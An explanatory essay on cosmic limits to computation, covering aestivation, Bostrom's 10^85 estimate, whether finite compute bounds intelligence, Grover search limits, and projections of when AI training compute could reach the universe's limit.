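Space cools because expansion stretches the microwave background, whose temperature falls in inverse proportion to the distances between galaxies. For it to drop from 2.7 to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, those distances must grow by a factor of about 10^30. This takes 69 e-foldings, the natural logarithm of 10^30, where each e-folding is growth by a factor of e (about 2.718). One e-folding lasts 1/H, where H is the expansion rate. That is 14 billion years at today's rate and about 17 billion at the rate the universe will settle into, so the cooling takes between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion years (own calculation). Ord gives 1.4 trillion, about a hundred times the present age of the universe.

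The Local Group will have been alone for most of that time. A civilisation has to gather anything it wants to use in one place within about 150 billion years, when the background will be only 6,000 times colder than now. Ord concludes that, for a civilisation that needs to combine its results, computing in a billion galaxies might achieve only as much as waiting 500 billion years and computing in one. The civilisation would have to send the results from distant galaxies while space was still relatively warm.

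If the results never have to be combined, however, each cluster of galaxies could keep its own matter and compute once the universe had cooled. Ord puts the energy of the affectable universe at about 10^70 joules, of which 31 per cent is not dark energy. Using all of that 31 per cent at the horizon temperature would erase about 10^122 bits (own calculation), a hundred times Krauss and Starkman's total. If only 2 per cent of the matter were usable, the total would fall to about 2 × 10^120.

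### Sleeping until the universe is cold

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses the cooling of the universe to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe has had so long to produce them. It argues that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources early, then do almost nothing for a trillion years, because each joule will eventually power about 10^30 times as much computation. The paper calls this strategy aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. It estimates that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used in the final cold, would power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe converted today.

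Their hypothesis requires that some civilisations matured long before ours, spread over large volumes, kept control of them and agreed internally to wait. The sleepers must also be almost invisible. This last condition is less demanding than it seems. Astronomers would have noticed if someone were switching off stars on a large scale, but a sleeping civilisation can let them burn. A typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so switching it off would save little if the rest of the mass could later become fuel. The hypothesis does predict that sleepers would suppress more serious losses, such as gas blown out of galaxies.

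Reversible computing doesn't remove the incentive to wait, because the erasures needed to correct errors also become cheaper in the cold.

But using the cold is extremely slow, because a cold object radiates heat very weakly. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation 330 million light years across that burns the ordinary matter of a supercluster, a large grouping of galaxies. At 10^-8 kelvin, it could erase 10^93 bits, but this would take 5.7 × 10^44 years at 10^10 watts, about the power of a large power station today. They regard this as the more realistic case because below that temperature heat is no longer the main cause of errors, and further cooling does less to prevent them.

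The total rises to 10^115 bits near 10^-30 kelvin, but getting rid of the heat from each erasure would take 10^17 years, so finishing would take about 10^132 years (own calculation, multiplying the two). Matter may not last that long. If protons decay, which nobody has observed, a civilisation might have only about 10^33 years and would have to run at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin to use all its fuel in that time. Sandberg and colleagues give 10^80 erasures for this case, which looks like a slip because their figures for power, duration and temperature give about 2 × 10^90 (own calculation).

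### Would it have to wait?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for sleeping rests on a hidden assumption. As they read it, and Sandberg confirmed that their reading was fair, the original argument assumes that a civilisation's stored energy can do work but cannot absorb entropy. All the entropy from erased bits then has to go into the microwave background, so the energy needed to erase each bit depends on the background's temperature.

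The real universe has many other places to put entropy. Suppose a civilisation controls two bodies, one hot and one cold. An ideal heat engine between them can do work as heat flows from one to the other, and that work can move the entropy of unwanted bits into the colder body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits the civilisation can erase equals the bodies' negentropy, measured in bits, which is the difference between the entropy they started with and the most they could hold at the same total energy. This number doesn't depend on the background temperature.

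Using up this negentropy early also sacrifices nothing later. The energy remains in the two bodies as heat. If a civilisation keeps them insulated until the background is cold, heat flowing out to the background can power a second round of erasures. For matter with heat capacity C at temperature T_R, and a background at temperature T, the number of bits this second round can erase is:

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

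When the background is very cold, this comes to almost exactly CT_R/(kT ln 2), which is the stored heat divided by the Landauer limit. At this stage, the civilisation gains by waiting for the background to cool. If it lets the heat flow out today, its matter cools to the background temperature and it gets only a small number of erasures. It can't make up the loss by using each later drop in temperature as it comes. The number of erasures from a drop of ΔT is proportional to (ΔT)², so a long series of tiny drops yields almost none.

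Bennett and colleagues add that a civilisation could postpone even this stage by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large insulated box and using it as a new cold body. Because the entropy stays inside the box, the civilisation keeps the option of recovering it. They conclude that a civilisation has no reason to hold back before it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. Since those with the most matter when space turns cold will benefit most, they see an extra incentive to expand now. That undermines aestivation as an explanation for why we see no signs of other civilisations.

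As the reply shows, a civilisation has no reason to stay idle, but it would still have to wait to perform anything like 10^120 erasures. Leaving gravity aside, the first stage could provide roughly 10^90 at most, because Lloyd estimates that the matter of the observable universe, converted to radiation, could hold no more than 10^90 bits of disorder. The remaining factor of 10^30 comes from releasing heat into a colder background that does not yet exist.

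Black holes may offer a partial alternative to waiting for space to cool. Sandberg and colleagues mention that the largest ones are far colder than space is today. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin. If such holes could take in the waste heat, 3.5 × 10^67 joules would be enough to erase about 6 × 10^106 bits (own calculation). This is far more than 10^90, but still thirteen orders of magnitude short.

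Both sides used a simple model in which the background can absorb any amount of heat. Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model might overturn their own conclusions and the ones they criticise, because an expanding universe leaves fewer and fewer photons in any region to carry heat away. They also doubt that insulation can keep matter warm for a trillion years.

### Bostrom's 10^85

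A much lower estimate is better known among people who write about the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how many operations a technologically mature civilisation could perform with machines that engineers have already outlined. He called the resources available to it the cosmic endowment. His answer multiplies three numbers:

10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second per star × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

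The first number is roughly how many stars probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could reach. Around each star, the civilisation builds a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors that captures most of the star's light. For a star like the Sun, that is about 10^26 watts. The computers erase bits and operate close to the Landauer limit. At room temperature, 10^26 watts is enough for 3.5 × 10^46 erasures per second (own calculation), which rounds to the second number. The third, about 30 billion years, is how long a typical star shines. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the same total of at least about 10^85 operations.

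Bostrom's figure is about 35 orders of magnitude below Krauss and Starkman's, and nearly all of the gap comes from temperature. His civilisation collects 10^20 × 10^26 × 10^18 = 10^64 joules, about 3,500 times less than theirs, because it uses only starlight. It also computes at a higher temperature, where each erasure takes about 10^32 times as much energy as at the horizon temperature. Together, the two factors make a gap of roughly 4 × 10^35 (own calculation).

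Bostrom presents 10^85 as a lower bound and acknowledges the same omissions. Reversible computing, colder surroundings or additional energy sources could each add orders of magnitude. His star count may also be too low, since Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

The estimate depends little on highly efficient hardware. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, a reference article, assumes 4 × 10^20 stars and only 10^42 operations per second for each. That works out at 10^-16 joules per operation, Reilly and Lloyd's estimate for a modern transistor. Over 10^18 seconds, the total would still be 4 × 10^80 operations (own calculation).

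Bostrom also assumes that no other civilisation is competing for the stars. A commenter on an online reprint of his passage raises Robin Hanson's speculative theory of "grabby aliens", in which fast-expanding civilisations fill the universe and run into one another. Humanity could then expand only as far as its neighbours' borders, well short of the cosmic horizon. Another commenter suggests dividing Bostrom's estimate by about a thousand to account for this, which would leave 10^82. That adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty about temperature.

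### From operations to astronomical waste

Writers on the long-term future use these totals to estimate how many lives are at stake. Bostrom estimates that 10^85 operations could support at least 10^58 human lives, assuming that the computers run emulations (detailed simulations of human brains) in pleasant virtual surroundings. That is about 10^27 operations per hundred-year life, or about 3 × 10^17 per second (own calculation).

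The argument built on such numbers is older than the book. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observed that if space could support enormous numbers of happy people, every year of delay in settling it loses potential lives. For a deliberately low estimate, Bostrom counted only the 10^13 stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and assumed 10^42 operations per second for each star. If one life takes 10^27 operations, a century of delay loses about 3 × 10^37 potential lives (own calculation).

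Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should put safety ahead of speed in developing technology, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. On Ord's figures, it takes about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the reachable universe. Raising the chance of eventual success by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about that length, provided the delay did no other harm. This is true whether the future holds 10^85 operations or 10^120, because the loss from delay and the gain from safety are both proportional to the total. The total matters more when someone weighs future lives against the interests of people alive now.

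Later writers have shifted the meaning of Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste". According to a reference entry on the term, those who cite it in support of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, usually mean the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly. The entry suggests calling this broader idea "astronomical stakes".

One objection is to converting operations into lives. A commenter on the reprint of Bostrom's passage accepts that the future could be huge but thinks it premature to put a number on its value. The figure of 10^58 uses the human life as its unit. Digital minds might be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of a much wider range of feeling than people, or they might live in swarms in which no individual has a clear identity. The objection doesn't affect the physical estimate of 10^85 operations, but it is a strong reason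 to distrust the figure of 10^58 lives, because more precise astronomy could not settle what counts as one life in a swarm.

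## Would a limit on computation also limit intelligence?

If the universe allows only a finite amount of computation, there may seem to be a limit on how intelligent anything can become. The argument runs:

1. Intelligence requires computation.
2. The computation that anyone could ever use is finite.
3. Therefore, intelligence is finite.

Premise 2 holds if dark energy stays roughly constant. Premise 1 has had notable opponents, and Chalmers replies to several of them in *The Singularity* (2010). The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks human thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But he still regards the brain as a mechanism. Any mechanism has a finite size and energy, so the limits on speed and memory should apply to it whether or not it runs an algorithm. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) applies the same limits to information processing in living things.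 A preprint, *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), assumes that any physically possible agent has finite memory, a finite processing rate and a finite channel to its surroundings.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a finite amount of intelligence can still be enormous. The argument doesn't establish how much intelligence each operation produces. It also leaves open whether "how much intelligence" means the number of minds, their speed or the ability of the best one, and a limit on computation affects each differently.

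### The number of minds

A common estimate of the human brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that this was more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives 10^15 to 10^16, based on counts of neurons and their connections, simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparisons between speech-recognition software and the part of the brain that handles hearing. The figure is contested, mainly because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters for thought.

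At a thousand elementary operations per FLOP, a brain performs about 10^18 operations per second, or 3 × 10^27 in a hundred-year life. The universe's total of 10^120 operations would be enough for 3 × 10^92 such lives. The roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived have used perhaps 10^38 operations in total, assuming an average lifespan of 30 years. Even the conservative version of Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could run 10^22 brains at once, more than a trillion times the world's population (all own calculations). If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, each of these exponents changes by three, which makes little difference to the comparison.

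More minds may not be much better at solving a problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the "stepping-on-toes effect" that economists build into models of research: L researchers make progress in proportion to L^λ, where λ is at most 1, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ were one half, a million times as many researchers would progress only a thousand times as fast. Hutter also sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the quality of the result, although ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants.

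Digital minds should cooperate better than people, since they can copy their memories exactly and share what each one learns. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, note that running more copies of an AI system doesn't make any single copy more intelligent, but an organisation of copies could be far more capable than any of its members. They would call a system superintelligent only if it could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years.

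### Speed and ability

Hutter separates speed from intelligence with a thought experiment about a society of software minds in a virtual world. If a faster computer speeds up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. They might eventually see only noise, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed data look random. Speed has exploded, but it is hard to say whether the inhabitants or the observers have witnessed an explosion of intelligence.

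The result is different if only the minds speed up. They have more time to think between observations, so their decisions should improve, up to the limit set by their information. If only their surroundings speed up, they have more information for each decision but less time to think. Extra computation improves decisions only when a mind has a method that makes good use of it. Hutter adds that some search and planning programs reach the best possible answer if they run for long enough, but on realistic learning problems most programs level off below it.

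In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) makes the same point with a dog, which would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game, though he grants that this is speculation. He also points out that a faster processor can recognise live speech when an old one is too slow. This example shows that speed helps a machine meet a deadline if it already has a method for the task.

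Speed alone could still change the world a great deal. Ord observes that if AI made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress. Experiments would limit the gain in some fields, because crops, patients and economies would take just as long to respond.

### How large can one mind be?

The speed of light forces a trade-off between a mind's size and its speed. Suppose that, in a single mind, any part must be able to send a signal to any other part and receive a reply within one moment of thought. If a moment lasts a tenth of a second, roughly as in people, the mind can be at most 15,000 kilometres across, slightly wider than the Earth. If it thinks a million times faster, it can be at most 15 metres across (own calculation).

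A mind that thinks ten times faster must be a tenth as wide, so it has a thousandth of the volume. Each moment is also a tenth as long. If both minds have equally dense hardware, the faster one can perform only one ten-thousandth as many operations in each moment (own calculation).

Genewein and colleagues imagine collectives of nearly identical AI systems that share knowledge continuously, even over large distances. This could work on one planet, but a message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years. Across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, an exchange takes about 200,000 years. Systems that far apart could share discoveries, but they could not work through a problem together step by step.

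A slow enough mind could avoid this division. If each of its moments lasted 200,000 years, it could extend across the galaxy and still be one mind by the definition above. Krauss and Starkman's central computer could also avoid it, because it gathers its energy in one place and has no deadline. Light delay therefore doesn't reduce how much thinking a single mind could do in total, but it makes a very large mind too slow to deal with anything that happens quickly.

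### What 10^120 operations cannot search

The clearest limit on ability is in exhaustive search, which means trying every candidate until one works. A string of n bits has 2^n possible values. At one operation per candidate, the universal total of 10^120 operations, or about 2^399, is enough to try every string of about 399 bits. A 20-by-20 grid of black and white squares has 2^400 possible patterns, slightly too many to try them all. A 21-by-21 grid has about two trillion times as many.

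More computation helps very little with such a search, because each extra bit doubles the work. Bostrom's 10^85 operations would be enough to search 282 bits. Having 10^35 times as many operations, or 10^120, would add only about 116 bits (own calculation).

In a blog post, *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2014) uses a figure of 10^122, or roughly 2^406, for the operations the visible universe has performed so far. He concludes that even the entire universe, used as a quantum computer, could not try all combinations of 500 bits. A secret key of that length would then be safe from any superintelligence that had to guess it.

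The claim is right for ordinary computers but doesn't account for Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for finding the one correct item among N. The computer starts in an equal blend of all N items, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of an item's amplitude is the chance of observing it. Each step reverses the sign of the correct item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. At first, each step adds about 2/√N to the correct item's amplitude. After about (π/4)√N steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the correct item.

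For 500 bits, the search takes about 0.79 × 2^250, or 1.4 × 10^75, steps. Even if each step took a million elementary operations, the search would need about 10^81 operations, far fewer than Omohundro's 10^122 and fewer than Bostrom's 10^85 (own calculation). The number of operations therefore does not rule out the search.

Time is a much bigger obstacle. The steps have to happen one after another, and at a billion per second they would take about 4.5 × 10^58 years. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* proves that the best way to share the work among many machines is to give each one its own part of the list. In T steps, S machines can then search only about S × T² candidates, so using a million times as many machines makes the search only a thousand times faster.

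Searching for a 500-bit key with Grover's algorithm within 30 billion years, at a billion steps per second, would take about 2 × 10^96 machines. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store only 10^90 bits. At 10^19 steps per second, the rate at which bits flip in his exploding laptop, the search would still take 2 × 10^76 machines (own calculations). Omohundro's 500-bit key is therefore safe in practice from any search that must finish within that time, but not for the reason he gives. His argument from counting operations would work for keys of about 800 bits, for which Grover's algorithm needs around 10^120 steps.

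### Better methods and more operations

The same proof shows that no quantum method can beat Grover's algorithm on an unstructured search, where a wrong guess gives no hint about the right answer. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) treats this as settled and concludes that a faster search requires changing the problem. It studies partial search, an easier task that only finds which block of a database contains the item, and shows that a straightforward way of running it on many machines does no better than known ways of distributing Grover's algorithm. For unstructured search, quantum computers only halve the effective number of bits, although Yampolskiy suggests that they would avoid most limits from computational complexity.

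Most problems have some structure, and a method that exploits it can help far more than a larger computer could. A hundred books can stand on a shelf in about 10^158 orders, so trying each one to find the alphabetical order would take far more than 10^120 operations. Sorting the books in small groups and then merging the groups takes fewer than 600 comparisons (own calculation).

Board games show the same thing. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows up to about 10^172 arrangements (own calculation). Nobody could examine them all, and Hutter thinks even a computer made from all the matter in the universe probably could not play Go perfectly. Yet the program AlphaGo plays better than any human. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic task, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. For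 example, programs learn which moves are worth considering and estimate who is winning without playing the game to the end.

Better methods cannot solve every problem. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. The size of the universe therefore makes no difference to whether an ordinary computer can solve them.

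### Measures that can reach infinity

Whether intelligence has a maximum depends partly on how one measures it. Hutter uses a scale from 0 to 1 that he developed with Shane Legg. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle specify, giving simpler tasks more weight. AIXI gets the highest score. It is an ideal agent that considers every computable theory of its surroundings, favours the simpler ones and plans for the best long-term result. AIXI needs infinite computation, so no real machine could equal it. On this scale, intelligence would have a maximum even in a universe with no limit on computation.

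The same progress could look infinite on a different scale. If I is an agent's score, 1/(1 − I) rises without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter doubts that this scale means much in a simple world such as chess, because a perfect player is only slightly better than one that scores 0.999. But he adds that a tiny advantage might be decisive if advanced agents were competing with each other.

Ord gives a practical example, the average time a system runs between failures. As the system's reliability rises to 100 per cent, this time rises to infinity, and nothing strange happens. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly already scores infinity on this measure, with hardly any computation. So even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that intelligence is finite on every measure.

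He makes a similar point about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a system completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly and for any length of time, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems.

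### Ceilings on growth

Ord lists six ceilings at which AI might stop improving. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Ceiling | Why improvement stops | Would more computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, loses unfair games and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead | No |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | Even the best hardware and software need matter and energy | Yes |
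| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Yes, and so would a new type of hardware |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste much of its computation | Somewhat, but a new type of algorithm might help more |
| Training data | Some knowledge is missing from the data, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words | Only where simulation can replace the missing data |
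| Earlier limits | The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stall it | Unclear |

The total amount of computation possible in the universe directly affects only the second ceiling. An AI could also stop improving well below that ceiling, and different AI systems could stop at different levels.

Ord also considers how growth would slow down. His model depends on the generation time, the time an AI system takes to produce an improved version of the technology. If the first improvement takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many improvements fit into four years. But this requires the generation time to fall to zero, which Ord thinks very unlikely. Some steps, such as developing a new way to make chips, can take decades, while designing a better training process takes months. AI could shorten these steps, but probably not without limit.

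If the generation time reaches a minimum and each round still improves capability by the same percentage, capability grows exponentially. Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might have several phases. First, human researchers drive exponential growth. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the research and shortens each round. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until it levels off at one of the ceilings.

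The levelling-off resembles logistic growth, in which capability A grows at the rate kA(1 − A/K), where k is the initial growth rate and K is the height of the plateau. While A is much smaller than K, the last factor is almost 1 and growth looks exponential, so early data are almost no help in estimating K.

### Could the limit be near human level?

Walsh argues that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, but little reason to think any limit must be far above it. The limits he cites include physical laws and limits that emerge in complex systems, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships that people seem able to maintain. He still expected in 2016 that machines would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth would follow.

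Chalmers thinks a limit on intelligence near human level is unlikely, because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached that limit. Hutter agrees that there is no good argument that humans are near the limit, though he cannot rule it out.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. This is about 1/600,000 of the 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule that Forethought estimates as the maximum for machines that erase bits (own calculation). So if intelligence has a limit near human level, a shortage of physically possible computation is probably not the cause.

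Recent results are also evidence against Walsh's suggestion. AlphaGo already exceeds human ability at Go. Genewein and colleagues list newer AI achievements, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. These results cover only a few fields, but they make it hard to argue that human mathematicians or Go players are near the limit of what is possible. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together are counted.

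Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is stronger. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, infinitely many improvements might do no more than double a system's intelligence. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which intelligence rises by 10 per cent in one generation, then by 5 per cent, then by 2.5 per cent. If the pattern continued, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level (own calculation).

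Yampolskiy answers that diminishing gains can still add up to infinity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, although each term is smaller than the last. This is correct but offers little help in a finite universe. Even if each term took only one operation, 10^120 operations would bring the sum to just 277 (own calculation).

Chalmers's better reply is that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he helped to invent the computer. Chalmers suspects that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would often lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger. But he accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle that comes from the nature of intelligence itself.

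Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns. He pointed out that people had made all the advances in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. This is no longer entirely true. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found better circuits for chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, the central calculation in neural networks. People still choose most of the problems, so these examples only partly answer his objection.

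### What more compute has bought so far

Genewein and colleagues divide the recent growth of AI into three parts. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold (sixfold, according to a 2025 estimate). With the threefold figure, these multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better software. Software has therefore been improving faster than hardware, and physical limits on computation apply only to hardware.

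How much capabilities will improve with more effective compute is much less certain. In a neural network, errors usually fall smoothly as the model, its data and its compute grow together. Simple formulas predict this decline well over a limited range, but some break down beyond it. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between as effective compute grows exponentially. They also say that algorithms that approximate AIXI by brute force need very rapid growth in compute to improve steadily.

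The International AI Safety Report found that progress on many benchmarks has accelerated, which suggests that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly over time. But effective compute has grown about tenfold a year over the same period, so each tenfold increase might still bring only a modest gain. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

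Much recent progress has also come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord warns that even with unlimited effective compute, performance may level off in fields where nobody can reliably score an answer. Progress there would depend more on finding better sources of feedback.

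## When would AI compute reach the universe's limit if growth never slowed?

If the largest AI training run kept growing fivefold every year, then in about 134 years a single run would reach Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. The speed of light would end such growth long before then, so this is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It mainly shows that the date depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact size of the limit.

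### The formula

If an amount grows by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a limit is:

years = log(limit / present amount) / log(yearly growth factor)

With logarithms to base 10, the top of the fraction is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and the bottom is the number gained each year. Growing fivefold each year adds 0.699 orders of magnitude, so each order of magnitude takes about 1.4 years.

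Krauss and Starkman's limit covers all future computation, whereas the formula counts only one training run at a time. This difference hardly affects the date. If each year's largest run uses five times as much compute as the previous year's, it uses four times as much as all the earlier years' largest runs combined. Counting those earlier runs would bring the date forward by less than two months (own calculation).

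### How fast AI compute is growing

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some newer models have probably used more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, the data centre could repeat Grok 4's training in about four days (own calculation, at 10^15 operations per second per chip on 16-bit numbers). If the largest run has kept to the trend, it reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026 (own calculation). That would not change the date of reaching the limit, because the trend already includes that growth.

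Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Developers did this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

The growth rate depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI analyzed models released up to May 2024 and found that compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for all notable models, and 5.3-fold for those among the ten largest at release. Growth among the largest models seems to have slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. If the analysis includes two unusually large Go-playing systems from just before the slowdown, the later rate drops to 3.3-fold.

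Growth may have slowed because early researchers were using far less compute than they could have, which let them scale up quickly until training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP. After that, they needed better hardware and large clusters of chips built for the purpose. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. It also tested whether growth has been speeding up and found no strong evidence of this, but could not rule it out.

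Epoch AI settled on a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year for training compute and checked it by projecting forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The projection for March 2023 is 10^25 FLOP at fourfold growth and 3 × 10^25 at fivefold, and GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10^25. Average growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 4.3-fold a year (own calculation), which is also within Epoch AI's range.

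The world's installed AI compute is growing more slowly. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* defines this unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, so a Google TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, counts as 2.3 units. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies that an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second. The world's AI chips could therefore perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, or 9.5 × 10^29 in a year, if they all ran continuously at full speed (own calculation).

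Epoch AI earlier estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also reported that capacity tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

Sales of new chips point to a similar rate. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Installed compute is the sum of past sales minus retired chips, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown in sales, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

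### The results

The limit is 2.7 × 10^93 times the compute used in the largest training run today, a gap of 93.4 orders of magnitude. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, or 0.699 orders of magnitude, it would reach the limit in 134 years, in 2159. Fourfold annual growth would take 155 years, until 2180.

The table also shows the time to reach 10^88, the number of bits that the same energy could erase at room temperature. The table counts each FLOP as one operation on one bit (own calculations).

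| Measure of AI compute | Present amount | Yearly growth | Years to 10^88 | Years to 1.35 × 10^120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6x | 79 | 120 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5x | 88 | 134 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4x | 102 | 155 |
| Installed compute, one year's output | 9.5 × 10^29 operations | 3x | 122 | 189 |
| Installed compute, one year's output | 9.5 × 10^29 operations | 2.5x | 146 | 227 |

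The largest training run cannot keep growing fivefold a year while installed compute grows only 2.5-fold, because it has to run on installed chips. It can grow faster than the total for a while if leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But at these rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world for a year by the mid-2030s (own calculation). After that, it could grow only as fast as the installed total. Present trends therefore fit the 227-year wait, which ends around 2250, better than the 134-year wait.

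Even 227 years is an overestimate if machines keep erasing bits as they compute. The limit is based on how cold space will be in the far future, but in 2250 space will be almost exactly as warm as it is now. At room temperature, the energy would run out after 146 years of growth in installed compute. Moving the machines into space at 2.7 kelvin would add only about five years (own calculation).

Reversible machines could avoid this limit on heat, but the Margolus-Levitin bound would still limit the speed of any conventional design. Computers using all of Krauss and Starkman's 3.5 × 10^67 joules could perform about 7 × 10^108 operations in a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a year-long run would reach that total after about 117 years (own calculation). No year-long run could therefore use the full 10^120 operations, however little heat the machines gave off.

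### What moves the date

The next table shows how different assumptions would change the wait of 134 years (own calculations).

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Limit a million times higher or lower | 8.6 years later or sooner |
| Only 2 per cent of the matter is usable | 2.4 years sooner |
| Bostrom's 10^85 operations as the limit | 50 years sooner |
| Reversible machines with one error in a trillion steps | 15 years later |
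| Largest training run already ten times bigger | 1.4 years sooner |
| Each FLOP counts as a thousand operations | 4.3 years sooner |
| Logarithmic growth rate halved, from 5x to 2.24x a year | 134 years later |

A millionfold error in the limit changes the date by less than nine years, because compute that grows fivefold a year increases a millionfold in that time. If compute gained half as many orders of magnitude each year, it would take twice as long to reach the limit, whatever the limit is.

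Uncertainty in the measured growth rate affects the date more than most disputes about physics do. The confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold growth a year, so compute would reach the limit in 155 years at the low end and 120 at the high end, a difference of 35 years. At fivefold growth, the limit would have to change by about 24 orders of magnitude to move the date that far (own calculation). Of the physical assumptions, only temperature makes a comparable difference. Computing at room temperature instead of the horizon temperature lowers the limit by 32 orders of magnitude and brings the date forward by 46 years.

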